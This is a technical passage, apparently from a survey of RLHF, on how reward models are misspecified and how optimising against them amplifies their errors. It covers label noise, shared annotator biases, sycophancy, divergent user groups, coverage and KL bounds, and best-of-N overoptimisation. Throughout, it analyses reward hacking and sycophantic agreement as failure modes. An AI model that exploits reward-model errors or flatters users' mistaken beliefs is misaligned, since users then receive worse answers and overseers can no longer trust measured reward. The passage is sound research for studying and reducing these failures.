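| *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* | Not comparable | 77% when three AI verdicts were unanimous, 58% when they split |
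| *EUDAIMONIA* | κ within 0.05 of the judge's | 87%, κ = 0.71 |

An AI judge may agree with the majority more often than two people agree with each other without being better than a person, because a majority vote cancels some individual mistakes. If everyone independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, two people agree 62.5% of the time, but one person agrees with the majority of three others 67% of the time. *STATe-of-Thoughts* includes a fairer test, which removes one person at a time and compares both that person and the judge with the rest. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84% of these comparisons.

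AI judges do worst where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns, and the AI judge was more accurate where they agreed more. Adding more AI judges has limited benefit. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote among eight AI judges was less accurate than one small judge trained on human preferences, which suggests that the eight shared many errors.

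### Random flips and shared bias

The Bradley-Terry model allows for some disagreement between labels, because it gives the lower-reward response a chance of winning each comparison. Labelling mistakes beyond this distort the reward, and the distortion depends on whether they are random.

Suppose annotators reverse a fraction f of labels at random. A response that would have won with probability p now wins with probability f + (1 − 2f)p. With f = 0.2, the reward model learns a true reward gap of 1 as 0.57, a gap of 2 as 0.99 and a gap of 4.6 as 1.35. The ranking stays the same, but the gaps shrink, and the largest shrink the most. The noise roughly halves modest gaps, which has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, so a developer can partly compensate by choosing a smaller β.

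Random flips also increase the number of labels needed to measure a near-even comparison to the same precision. At a flip rate of f, it takes 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at f = 0.2 and 9.3 times as many at f = 0.336, a rate researchers have tried in an experiment.

Taking a majority vote among several people reduces noise but exaggerates the reward gap between responses. If 60% of people prefer one response, the true gap is 0.41. A majority vote of five picks that response 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.77. Keeping the proportion of votes as a "soft" label avoids this, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such labels to train reward models that predict a spread as well as an average. Lambert notes that even when annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer, training typically discards this and uses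 only which one they chose, although *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found strong choices more repeatable than weak ones.

Bias shared by all annotators is worse than random label noise because it does not average out. Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 1 and a longer one has a true reward of 0.5. If 20% of labels flip at random, the learned gap shrinks to 0.30 but still favours the short answer. If instead every annotator gives the longer answer an extra point for its length, the longer answer wins 62% of comparisons and the learned gap is 0.5 in its favour. With 10,000 labels the standard error of that gap is 0.02, so the estimate is precise but has the wrong sign.

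Lambert lists several such biases. Annotators can put too much weight on the opening of an answer and can favour length, certain formatting, or flattery and agreement. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user already believes, is harder to detect and correct than a bias towards length or formatting because it comes from people's own reactions, which labelling instructions may not mention.

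Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this bias enters the reward. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they compare pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If Bradley-Terry holds and labels are unlimited, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive. They can be negative even if annotators favour agreement in most pairs, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

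They also tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This result could come from biased labels or from a reward model's inability to identify the right answer, and the test can't distinguish between them.

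### One reward for people who disagree

When groups of people want different things, a single reward can fit the labels fairly well without matching anyone's true rewards. Suppose a user asks for feedback on an essay, and the model can give a blunt, a balanced or a gentle reply. The true rewards for these replies are 2, 0 and −2 for 60% of people, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other 40%. Each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

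In the pooled labels, the blunt reply beats the balanced one 57.6% of the time, and the balanced reply beats the gentle one equally often. A single Bradley-Terry reward that fits both rates would predict that blunt beats gentle 64.9% of the time, but the true rate is 59.6%. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best compromise puts a reward gap of 0.23 between neighbouring replies. Its predictions are all within two percentage points of the true rates, so a check of predicted win rates would hardly reveal a problem, but even unlimited labels would not remove the remaining error.

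The effect on users is much larger. If the reference policy gives each of the three replies a third of the time and β = 1, the best policy for the learned reward gives them 41%, 33% and 26% of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.31 for the majority and −0.31 for the minority. With a separate policy for each group, both would get 1.70.

The learned reward also differs from the groups' average reward, which has a gap of 0.4 in this example. In other cases, the two rank the responses differently. If 70% of people prefer response a by 1 and 30% prefer b by 4, the average reward is higher for b by 0.5, but a wins 51.7% of comparisons, so the learned reward is slightly higher for a. Each person contributes at most one win per comparison, so the pooled labels understate strong preferences.

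Pooled pairwise labels may not even show that separate groups exist. A 57.6% win rate could come from two opposed groups or from one group with a mild preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. Some datasets also lack the information needed to compare groups of annotators. Jha could not do so with PRISM, where only one person rates each conversation, or with HelpSteer2, which provides combined scores without annotators' identities.

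Even when the groups are known, one must still choose how to weigh them. One option is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. According to *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), this requires labels to identify that group, in addition to those needed to learn the rewards.

### Cycles and missing context

Preferences can also form a cycle. A reader might prefer a to b because a is more accurate, b to c because b is clearer, and c to a because c is much shorter. Suppose each of these preferences holds in 70% of comparisons. A reward that ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, so no reward can match all three preferences. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit gives a, b and c the same reward and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

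The fitted reward then depends on which pairs are in the dataset. If the dataset contains no comparisons of a with c, the fitted reward implies that a beats c 84% of the time, when c actually wins 70% of the time. A group can have circular preferences even when no individual does, for instance if equal numbers of people rank the responses a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, and annotators favour agreement on the paper's log-odds measure but the fitted reward favours correction.

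Missing context causes a different kind of failure, because the reward r(x,y) depends only on the prompt and the response, while a person's choice may depend on things that neither contains. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, one written with access to personal details from earlier conversations and one without. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other 42%, and called the rest about the same. Without access to those details, a reward model has to treat these differences between users as noise. Including them in the input x can turn this misspecification into an ordinary estimation problem. In the same study, the details were useful only with labels that showed how people wanted the model to use them. A reward model that received the details and learned from these users' choices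 predicted strong preferences with 73% accuracy, while general-purpose reward models that also received them averaged only 59%.

AI judges' verdicts also depend on context. In Jha's tests, three judges reversed their verdicts on 24–45% of items when the two answers swapped places. Asking one judge for a bare digit instead of a structured reply, with everything else fixed, changed its verdict on more than half of 500 items.

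### Variance-reduced preference optimisation

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep a simple reward model that may be wrong and try to use the labels more efficiently. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), first trains an auxiliary model that predicts preferences without having to obey Bradley-Terry. It then fits the simple model to a loss with three parts:

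1. the usual loss on each observed label
2. minus the loss that the auxiliary model's predictions would give on the same pair
3. plus the same predicted loss, averaged over new pairs drawn from the reference policy.

If the labelled responses came from the reference policy, parts 2 and 3 are equal on average, so they do not change what the method estimates. They correct for chance variation in which pairs entered the dataset. As the circular preferences show, this can help when Bradley-Terry is wrong, because different pairs then imply different rewards and the fitted reward depends on which pairs were sampled. No correction is needed when Bradley-Terry is right, because every pair then implies the same rewards.

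Ye and colleagues prove that, for large M and an accurate auxiliary model, VRPO has no more variance than ordinary fitting, and typically has less when the reward model is misspecified. They also split the expected shortfall, measured in true reward without a KL penalty, into a misspecification term, a variance term and a small remainder. VRPO reduces the variance term, but the misspecification term is the same for both methods and does not shrink with M. VRPO therefore converges faster to the best fit that the misspecified model allows.

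With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VRPO's responses beat DPO's in about 80% of comparisons on a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The gain on a summarisation task was modest. Ye and colleagues suggest that their assumed reference policy was inaccurate there, because it was trained only on summaries that people preferred. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both tasks, so the results share the weaknesses of AI labels. VRPO also beat DPO on simulated film-review preferences that followed Bradley-Terry exactly, where the theory predicts no advantage for large M. Ye and colleagues suspect that DPO fitted those preferences poorly. Some of the gain on real data may have the same cause, and that part would not be evidence about misspecification.

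### Whether to keep Bradley-Terry

Defenders of the Bradley-Terry model treat it as an approximation and don't claim that it describes human values. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the approximation is local, and the reward represents whatever annotators respond to in the answers they saw. The RLHF Book calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. It is also convenient because the KL-regularised objective, DPO and best-of-N all need one number per response. Ye and colleagues kept it because more general preference models can require more computation and slow down policy training.

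Critics mainly object that a single number leaves out too much. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a label gives no reason for the choice, so the reward model has to guess one from patterns in similar examples. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem justifies summarising preferences by a single utility if they meet several consistency conditions. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that preferences in RLHF meet almost none of these conditions, because they drift over time, change with context and framing, can be circular, and mix many qualities.

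Both sides can be right about different uses. The fit in the essay example is within two percentage points, which is good for predicting how the average annotator would compare two typical answers but a poor basis for deciding what each user should receive. The defence also claims only a local fit, and policy optimisation moves the model away from the answers that annotators compared.

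## Why does optimising against a reward model enlarge its error?

A reward model learns from answers like those of the reference policy, and its average error on such answers is low. Optimisation then makes answers with a high learned reward more probable. Some of these answers are good and others are merely overrated, and the optimiser has no information to distinguish them. The trained policy's answers therefore tend to be more overrated than those the reward model learned from.

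### How optimisation favours overrated answers

With e = r̂ − r* as before, consider the policies that multiply each reference probability by exp(t·r̂) and then rescale. At t = 0 this gives the reference policy, and at t = 1/β it gives the policy that maximises Ĵ. As t grows, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with r̂. For the error, the rate is

Cov(e, r̂) = Var(e) + Cov(e, r*),

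taken over the current policy's answers. If the error is unrelated to the true reward, the last term is zero and the mean error rises at the rate Var(e), even if the reward model was right on average at the start. The mean true reward changes at the rate Var(r*) + Cov(e, r*), so it falls when the reward model overrates bad answers strongly enough.

In the three-answer example, the reward model overrates only C, the worst answer. At the reference policy, Var(e) is 0.81 and Cov(e, r*) is −0.39, so the mean error starts to rise at a rate of 0.81 − 0.39 = 0.42. The true reward has a variance of 0.41, so its mean starts to rise at a rate of 0.41 − 0.39 = 0.02, but it soon falls. Full optimisation raises the mean error from 0.30 to 0.95 and lowers the mean true reward from 0.30 to 0.15.

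A policy can improve even as the reward model's error grows. Suppose true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Optimisation then raises the mean true reward by 1/β and the mean error by 0.25/β. A fifth of the gain in measured reward is error, but the true reward keeps rising as β gets smaller. Optimisation makes the policy worse only if these assumptions fail, for example because errors are larger on worse answers or because extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows.

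### The coverage bound

The mean error under a policy π can be written as an average over the reference policy's answers, with each answer weighted by its probability ratio:

Σ_y π(y|x) e(x,y) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · e(x,y).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. So

mean error under π ≤ √( Σ_y π_ref(y|x) [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]² ) × √( Σ_y π_ref(y|x) e(x,y)² ) = C·ε.

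The first factor is the coverage coefficient C, which equals 1 when the two policies agree. For a policy that always gives one response, the coefficient is 1/√p, where p is that response's reference probability. In the example, always giving response C makes the coefficient 3.16. The second factor is ε, which here includes any constant offset.

For the fully optimised policy in the example, A, B and C contribute 0.09, 0.55 and 1.01 to C², which gives the earlier values of 1.28 for C and 1.22 for the bound. Removing the offset gives a tighter bound on the rise in mean error, which is at most √(C² − 1) times the error's standard deviation. Here that bound is 0.72, and the actual rise is 0.65.

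The bound is exact when the error on each answer is proportional to its probability ratio. This can nearly happen with a reward model that looks almost perfect. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that usually gives a good answer, with a true reward of 0, and rarely gives a bad one, with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad ones. If the reference policy gives bad answers 0.1% of the time and the reward model scores them 1, ε is only 0.063. With β = 1, the trained policy gives bad answers 0.27% of the time, but with β = 0.1 it gives them 96% of the time. C is then 30, and the mean error is 1.91, which matches C·ε to two decimal places.

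Labelling more of the reference policy's answers corrects this slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad answers, and each label reveals one answer's true reward and corrects only that answer's score. After a million labels, about 370 bad answers would still be overrated, and with β = 0.1 the trained policy would give one of them 89% of the time. A real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones, so it should need fewer labels, but only if the remaining bad answers resemble those already labelled.

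Dandapanthula and colleagues also bound the total shortfall J*(π*) − J*(π̃), where π̃ maximises Ĵ. The bound is 1/(2β) multiplied by the variance of the error on the labelled answers and by the largest probability ratio of any policy optimal for a reward between r* and r̂. In the three-answer example, the variance is 0.81 and the largest ratio is 3.18, for answer C, so the bound is 1.29. The actual shortfall is 0.594.

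The prompts can change as well as the answers. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a prompt-shift coefficient and a policy-shift coefficient. The first is the root mean square of the ratio between each prompt's probability in use and its probability in the labelled data. The second is the largest value of C computed for any single prompt. If medical questions make up 2% of labelled prompts but 10% of prompts in use, and the mix is otherwise the same, the prompt-shift coefficient is 1.15. If programming questions go from 1% to 50%, it is 5.0, so the bound on the error is five times as large even before the policy changes. A larger β reduces only the policy shift, and reducing the prompt shift requires labels on prompts that resemble those in use.

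### Low test error does not guarantee a good policy

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. The result gives some information about ε but none about C. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for a reward model that has a low average error but leads to a policy with high regret. Regret is the true reward lost relative to the best policy, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below some tolerance leads to a policy with low regret.

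Data that give every possible answer some probability are safe if the tolerance for error in the reward model is small enough. But the tolerance that guarantees this is smaller than the probability of the rarest answer, and the paper shows that this requirement is tight to within a factor of √2. The rarest of all possible 100-token answers has a probability of at most about 10^−470, and no test could confirm that a reward model's error is that small.

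Failures are easy to construct at any practical tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is an average error of 1% of the reward range, and 0.5% of the data consists of harmful answers in an unusual style, such as Lukas's example of a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model can give that style the highest reward, score everything else correctly and stay within the tolerance. The policy that maximises its reward then gives only harmful answers. If there are at least 100 such styles with no answers in common, at least one must make up no more than 1% of the data, so no data distribution is safe at a tolerance of 1%.

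Optimisation can enlarge a reward model's error even with a KL penalty, because the penalty for favouring a rare response grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, while the response's weight in the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability. For example, suppose the reference policy gives a response one time in a billion, β = 0.1, and all other responses have equal learned rewards. If this response's learned reward is 2.1 higher, the optimal policy gives it about half the time. If that excess is the reward model's only mistake, ε is about 0.00007. The paper proves a general version of this result for rewards fitted to comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.

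These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Lukas acknowledges that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how much of the observed failure of RLHF this mismatch explains.

### When a small KL divergence does not protect

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the trained policy's answers, whereas C² averages the ratio itself. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence and a large C. For example, if a policy gives some response 1% of the time and the reference policy gives it with probability 10^−12, the KL divergence can be as low as 0.22 nats while C is 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, overrating that response can add at most 0.01 to the mean error, but with unbounded rewards there is no such limit.

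*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that limiting the KL divergence can fail completely as a safeguard when the learned reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of the reward exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

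The proof constructs a policy by choosing a high reward threshold t and raising the total probability of answers above it to c/t, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. Each of these answers has a reward of at least t, so together they add at least about c to the mean reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q), where q is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. If q falls exponentially as t increases, log(1/q) grows as fast as t and this bound stays near c, but if q falls as a power of t, log(1/q) grows much more slowly and the divergence goes to zero.

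For c = 1, the table compares an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), with a power-law tail, q = t^(−3). The mean reward rises by about 1.0 in every exponential case and by 1.3 to 1.5 in the power-law cases.

| Threshold t | New probability above t | KL, exponential tail | KL, power-law tail | C, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.082 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0017 | 100 |

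With a power-law tail, a policy can thus gain the same learned reward with almost no KL divergence. By raising c as well, it can reach any learned reward within any KL limit. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, a tiny KL divergence leaves it almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain is error. The usual formula for the best policy also fails, because the average of exp(r̂/β) is infinite for every β. The normalising sum Z(x) is therefore infinite, and Ĵ has no maximum.

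The construction requires a heavy-tailed learned reward with a finite mean under the reference policy, but no assumption about how errors relate to true quality. It shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case true quality might still improve.

They also show that, under stronger assumptions, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. This holds if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. It can fail without independence. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact except on mediocre answers (true rewards between −1 and 1), where it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Choosing answers with ever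 higher learned rewards then brings the mean true reward back to 0, because the highest scores come from mediocre answers with large errors.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores on ordinary generated text were close to normally distributed, and only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Rewards over a finite set of answers can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so what matters in practice is whether the tail looks heavy over the range an optimiser can reach. Kwa and colleagues found no such tail, and suggest that true quality fell in earlier RLHF experiments because the reward model's errors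 depended on quality.

Limiting C protects against some errors that limiting the KL divergence does not, because the bound C·ε holds whenever ε is finite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result using Rényi divergences, a family that penalises large probability ratios more heavily than the KL divergence does. The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log C². For rewards whose tails fall like exp(−x^θ), with θ above 0, limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the mean learned reward, but doesn't guarantee that a gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward.

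### Best-of-N with a wrong reward model

We can calculate these effects exactly for best-of-N because its policy has a known formula. In the three-answer example, the learned reward ranks C first, B second and A last. Best-of-N therefore returns C whenever at least one of the N draws is C, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N.

| N | Probability of C | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | Mean error | √N·ε |
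|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 1.57 | −0.14 | 1.71 | 2.68 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 1.81 | −0.63 | 2.44 | 3.79 |

A second draw helps because it often replaces A with B. From N = 3 onwards, C is chosen often enough to outweigh this benefit, so the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which it is inevitable. The last column gives the coverage bound. Best-of-N can multiply a response's probability by at most N, so its C² is at most N and its mean error is at most √N·ε.

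*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result of best-of-N sampling depends mainly on answers whose learned rewards are in roughly the top 1/N. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers affects at most 1% of selections at N = 10, but up to 63% at N = 1,000. A test that averages over all answers can easily miss such a fault.

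They also analyse how best-of-N behaves as N grows, assuming that true rewards have a fixed range and errors are independent of them. A very high score then requires a large error, whatever the answer's quality. With normal errors, each further unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so better answers are still more likely to get the highest scores, and the true reward keeps rising. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, each further unit reduces the probability by the same factor, and the true reward levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, a further unit barely changes the probability, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the true reward returns to the reference policy's average.

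Even normally distributed errors can do more harm than this when they are larger on worse answers. In one of their simulations of this kind, best-of-N did worse than random selection, and in a failing case the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Failures were uncommon on real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation. With one of these models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32.

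In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) also conclude that light tails favour best-of-N and heavy tails favour pessimism. They estimate how heavy the tail is from the learned rewards for each prompt. But the tail of the scores may not show how good the highest-scoring answers are. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the highest scores was a poor predictor of where limiting N would help, although they did not test Best-of-Tails. For the same reason, scores that look normally distributed are weaker evidence that the errors are harmless.

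### How much reward best-of-N can lose

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound best-of-N's regret against any chosen comparison policy, such as one that always gives a correct answer. Regret here is the difference in expected true reward, with no KL penalty. C now describes the comparison policy, and the paper's coverage coefficient is C². For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, the regret is at most a constant times

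C² log(1/ε)/N + √N·ε.

The first term covers the risk that N draws contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the bound on how much the reward model overrates the answer that best-of-N selects, and it grows with N. With C² = 16, ε = 0.01 and the constant set to 1, the terms are:

| N | Too few good draws | Overrated choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
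| 100 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 600 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 2,500 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The sum is lowest near N = 600. At N = 10,000 it exceeds 1, the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. The constant is unknown, so the table shows how the bound changes with N but can't be used to choose N. Huang and colleagues prove that regret itself can grow with N in the worst case, with examples in which it is at least about √N·ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

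Some loss is unavoidable for any method that relies on the same reward model. Suppose two groups of answers each have a reference probability of 1/16, and the learned reward is the same for every answer. Consider two cases, one where the first group's true reward is 0.04 higher than that of all other answers, and one where the second group's is. In both cases, ε is 0.01, and a policy that draws only from the better group has C² = 16. We cannot tell which case holds by sampling more answers. Any method must give one of the groups at most half of its probability, so if that group is the better one, the method loses at least 0.02, or C·ε/2. Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound of C·ε/4 for any reference policy and any C² from 16 up to the largest value that policy allows.

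Best-of-N does not reach this limit in general. Even with the best choice of N, its worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If a better reward model cut ε by a factor of 1,000, the general limit would also fall by a factor of 1,000, but best-of-N's worst-case regret would fall only by a factor of 100. This is because drawing more answers makes it more likely that best-of-N finds a rare good one, but also more likely that the reward model overrates a bad one. InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm from the same paper, separates these two effects with a second setting and reaches the limit up to a constant factor.

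Best-of-N does much better under uniform coverage, which limits the comparison policy's largest probability ratio instead of its average ratio. If the largest ratio is 16, the first term of the bound becomes exp(−N/16). With ε = 0.01, the sum reaches its minimum of about 0.10 near N = 75, and the regret shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Uniform coverage arises when answers are either right or wrong. If the reference policy is correct one time in 16, a comparison policy that draws only from its correct answers multiplies the probability of each by exactly 16. The chance that N draws contain no correct answer falls exponentially with N, so fewer draws are enough.

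Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini with N = 8,192. Relative to the reference policy, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% with the weakest of four reward models and raised it by 13.1% with the largest. InferenceTimePessimism clearly beat best-of-N with the weakest reward model, but with the two largest, best-of-N did about as well or slightly better. They attribute best-of-N's good results to uniform coverage, and expect a larger gap between the two methods on tasks that grade the reasoning as well as the final answer.

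## How much optimisation can a given amount of preference data support?

Optimisation increases a reward model's error, and more labels reduce it. A developer with M comparisons therefore needs to know how far training can move the policy before true reward starts to fall. The KL budget, D, is the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

### Measuring the rise and fall of true reward

Using human labels to track true reward throughout training is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter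 policy against each learned reward, using best-of-N or PPO, and recorded the gold score. They normalised the gold scores so that the reference policy's scores had mean 0 and variance 1.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, it closely followed two curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a describes how fast the gold score rises, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Setting each derivative to zero gives the peak.

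| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

The gold score for best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2b), which a figure caption in the paper wrongly gives as the maximum score itself. For illustration, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N gold score peaks at 1.25 when the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 candidates, and the gain is gone by 25 nats. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36 at 7.4 nats, and the gain is gone by 55 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right for very small values of d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

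Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The curve still fitted when they tested it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* fitted every reward model size, and *b* fell as the reward model grew, so with larger reward models the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

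Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons, instead of once, lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for a and b in terms of M.

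Accuracy on held-out comparisons had looked more predictable. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted it roughly as a constant plus 0.015 times the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the logarithm is natural, ten times the data adds about 3.5 percentage points. The pattern looked quite different on a summarisation dataset.

### The KL divergence of best-of-N

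The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N has a short derivation. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the one best-of-N returns. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below a given u with probability u^N, so the largest has density N·u^(N−1). This density is also the ratio of best-of-N's probabilities to the reference policy's. Under it, the mean of log u is −1/N, and so

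KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N−1)/N.

| N | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8,192 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL in nats | 1.40 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 8.01 | 10.00 |

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score. Averaging the ratio's square instead of its logarithm gives a squared coverage coefficient of N²/(2N−1), about half the upper bound of N given by the largest ratio.

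With a finite set of responses, the formula overstates the KL divergence, but Beirami and colleagues show that the excess is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response. For N = 1,000, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 5 in a billion. That is plausible for long answers but not for short ones. If the reference policy gives one of two answers with equal probability, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at N = 1,000.

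A KL budget that suits best-of-N may not suit reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to reach overoptimisation. Some changes to a policy, such as favouring one of two equally scored wordings, increase the KL divergence without affecting the gold score or the learned reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

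### Whether a KL penalty raises the peak

Gao and colleagues varied the weight β of the KL penalty in PPO. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, a larger β raised the learned reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It also made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings, and most of their other runs had no penalty.

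*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward itself. The paper notes that some large reasoning models were trained successfully without the penalty. Some of these were trained with rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

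Newer experiments complicate the finding that only distance matters. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained summarisation models and judged them with a gold reward model. In some runs they periodically reset the penalty's reference policy to the current policy. With a 1-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. No weight on a penalty with a fixed reference policy gave as good a gold score at the same KL divergence from the initial model.

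In theory, k rounds of training with resets have the same optimum as a single run with penalty weight β/k, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r̂/β). The improvement must therefore come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the resets steer training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate.

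They also found that an ordinary penalty helped in one case. On AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won 52.8% of comparisons when trained with the penalty and 44.2% when trained without it, according to an AI judge. Both runs used early stopping, so the penalty did more than end training sooner. A KL budget is therefore best understood as a limit for one method and set of training settings.

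### A model with limited data and limited movement

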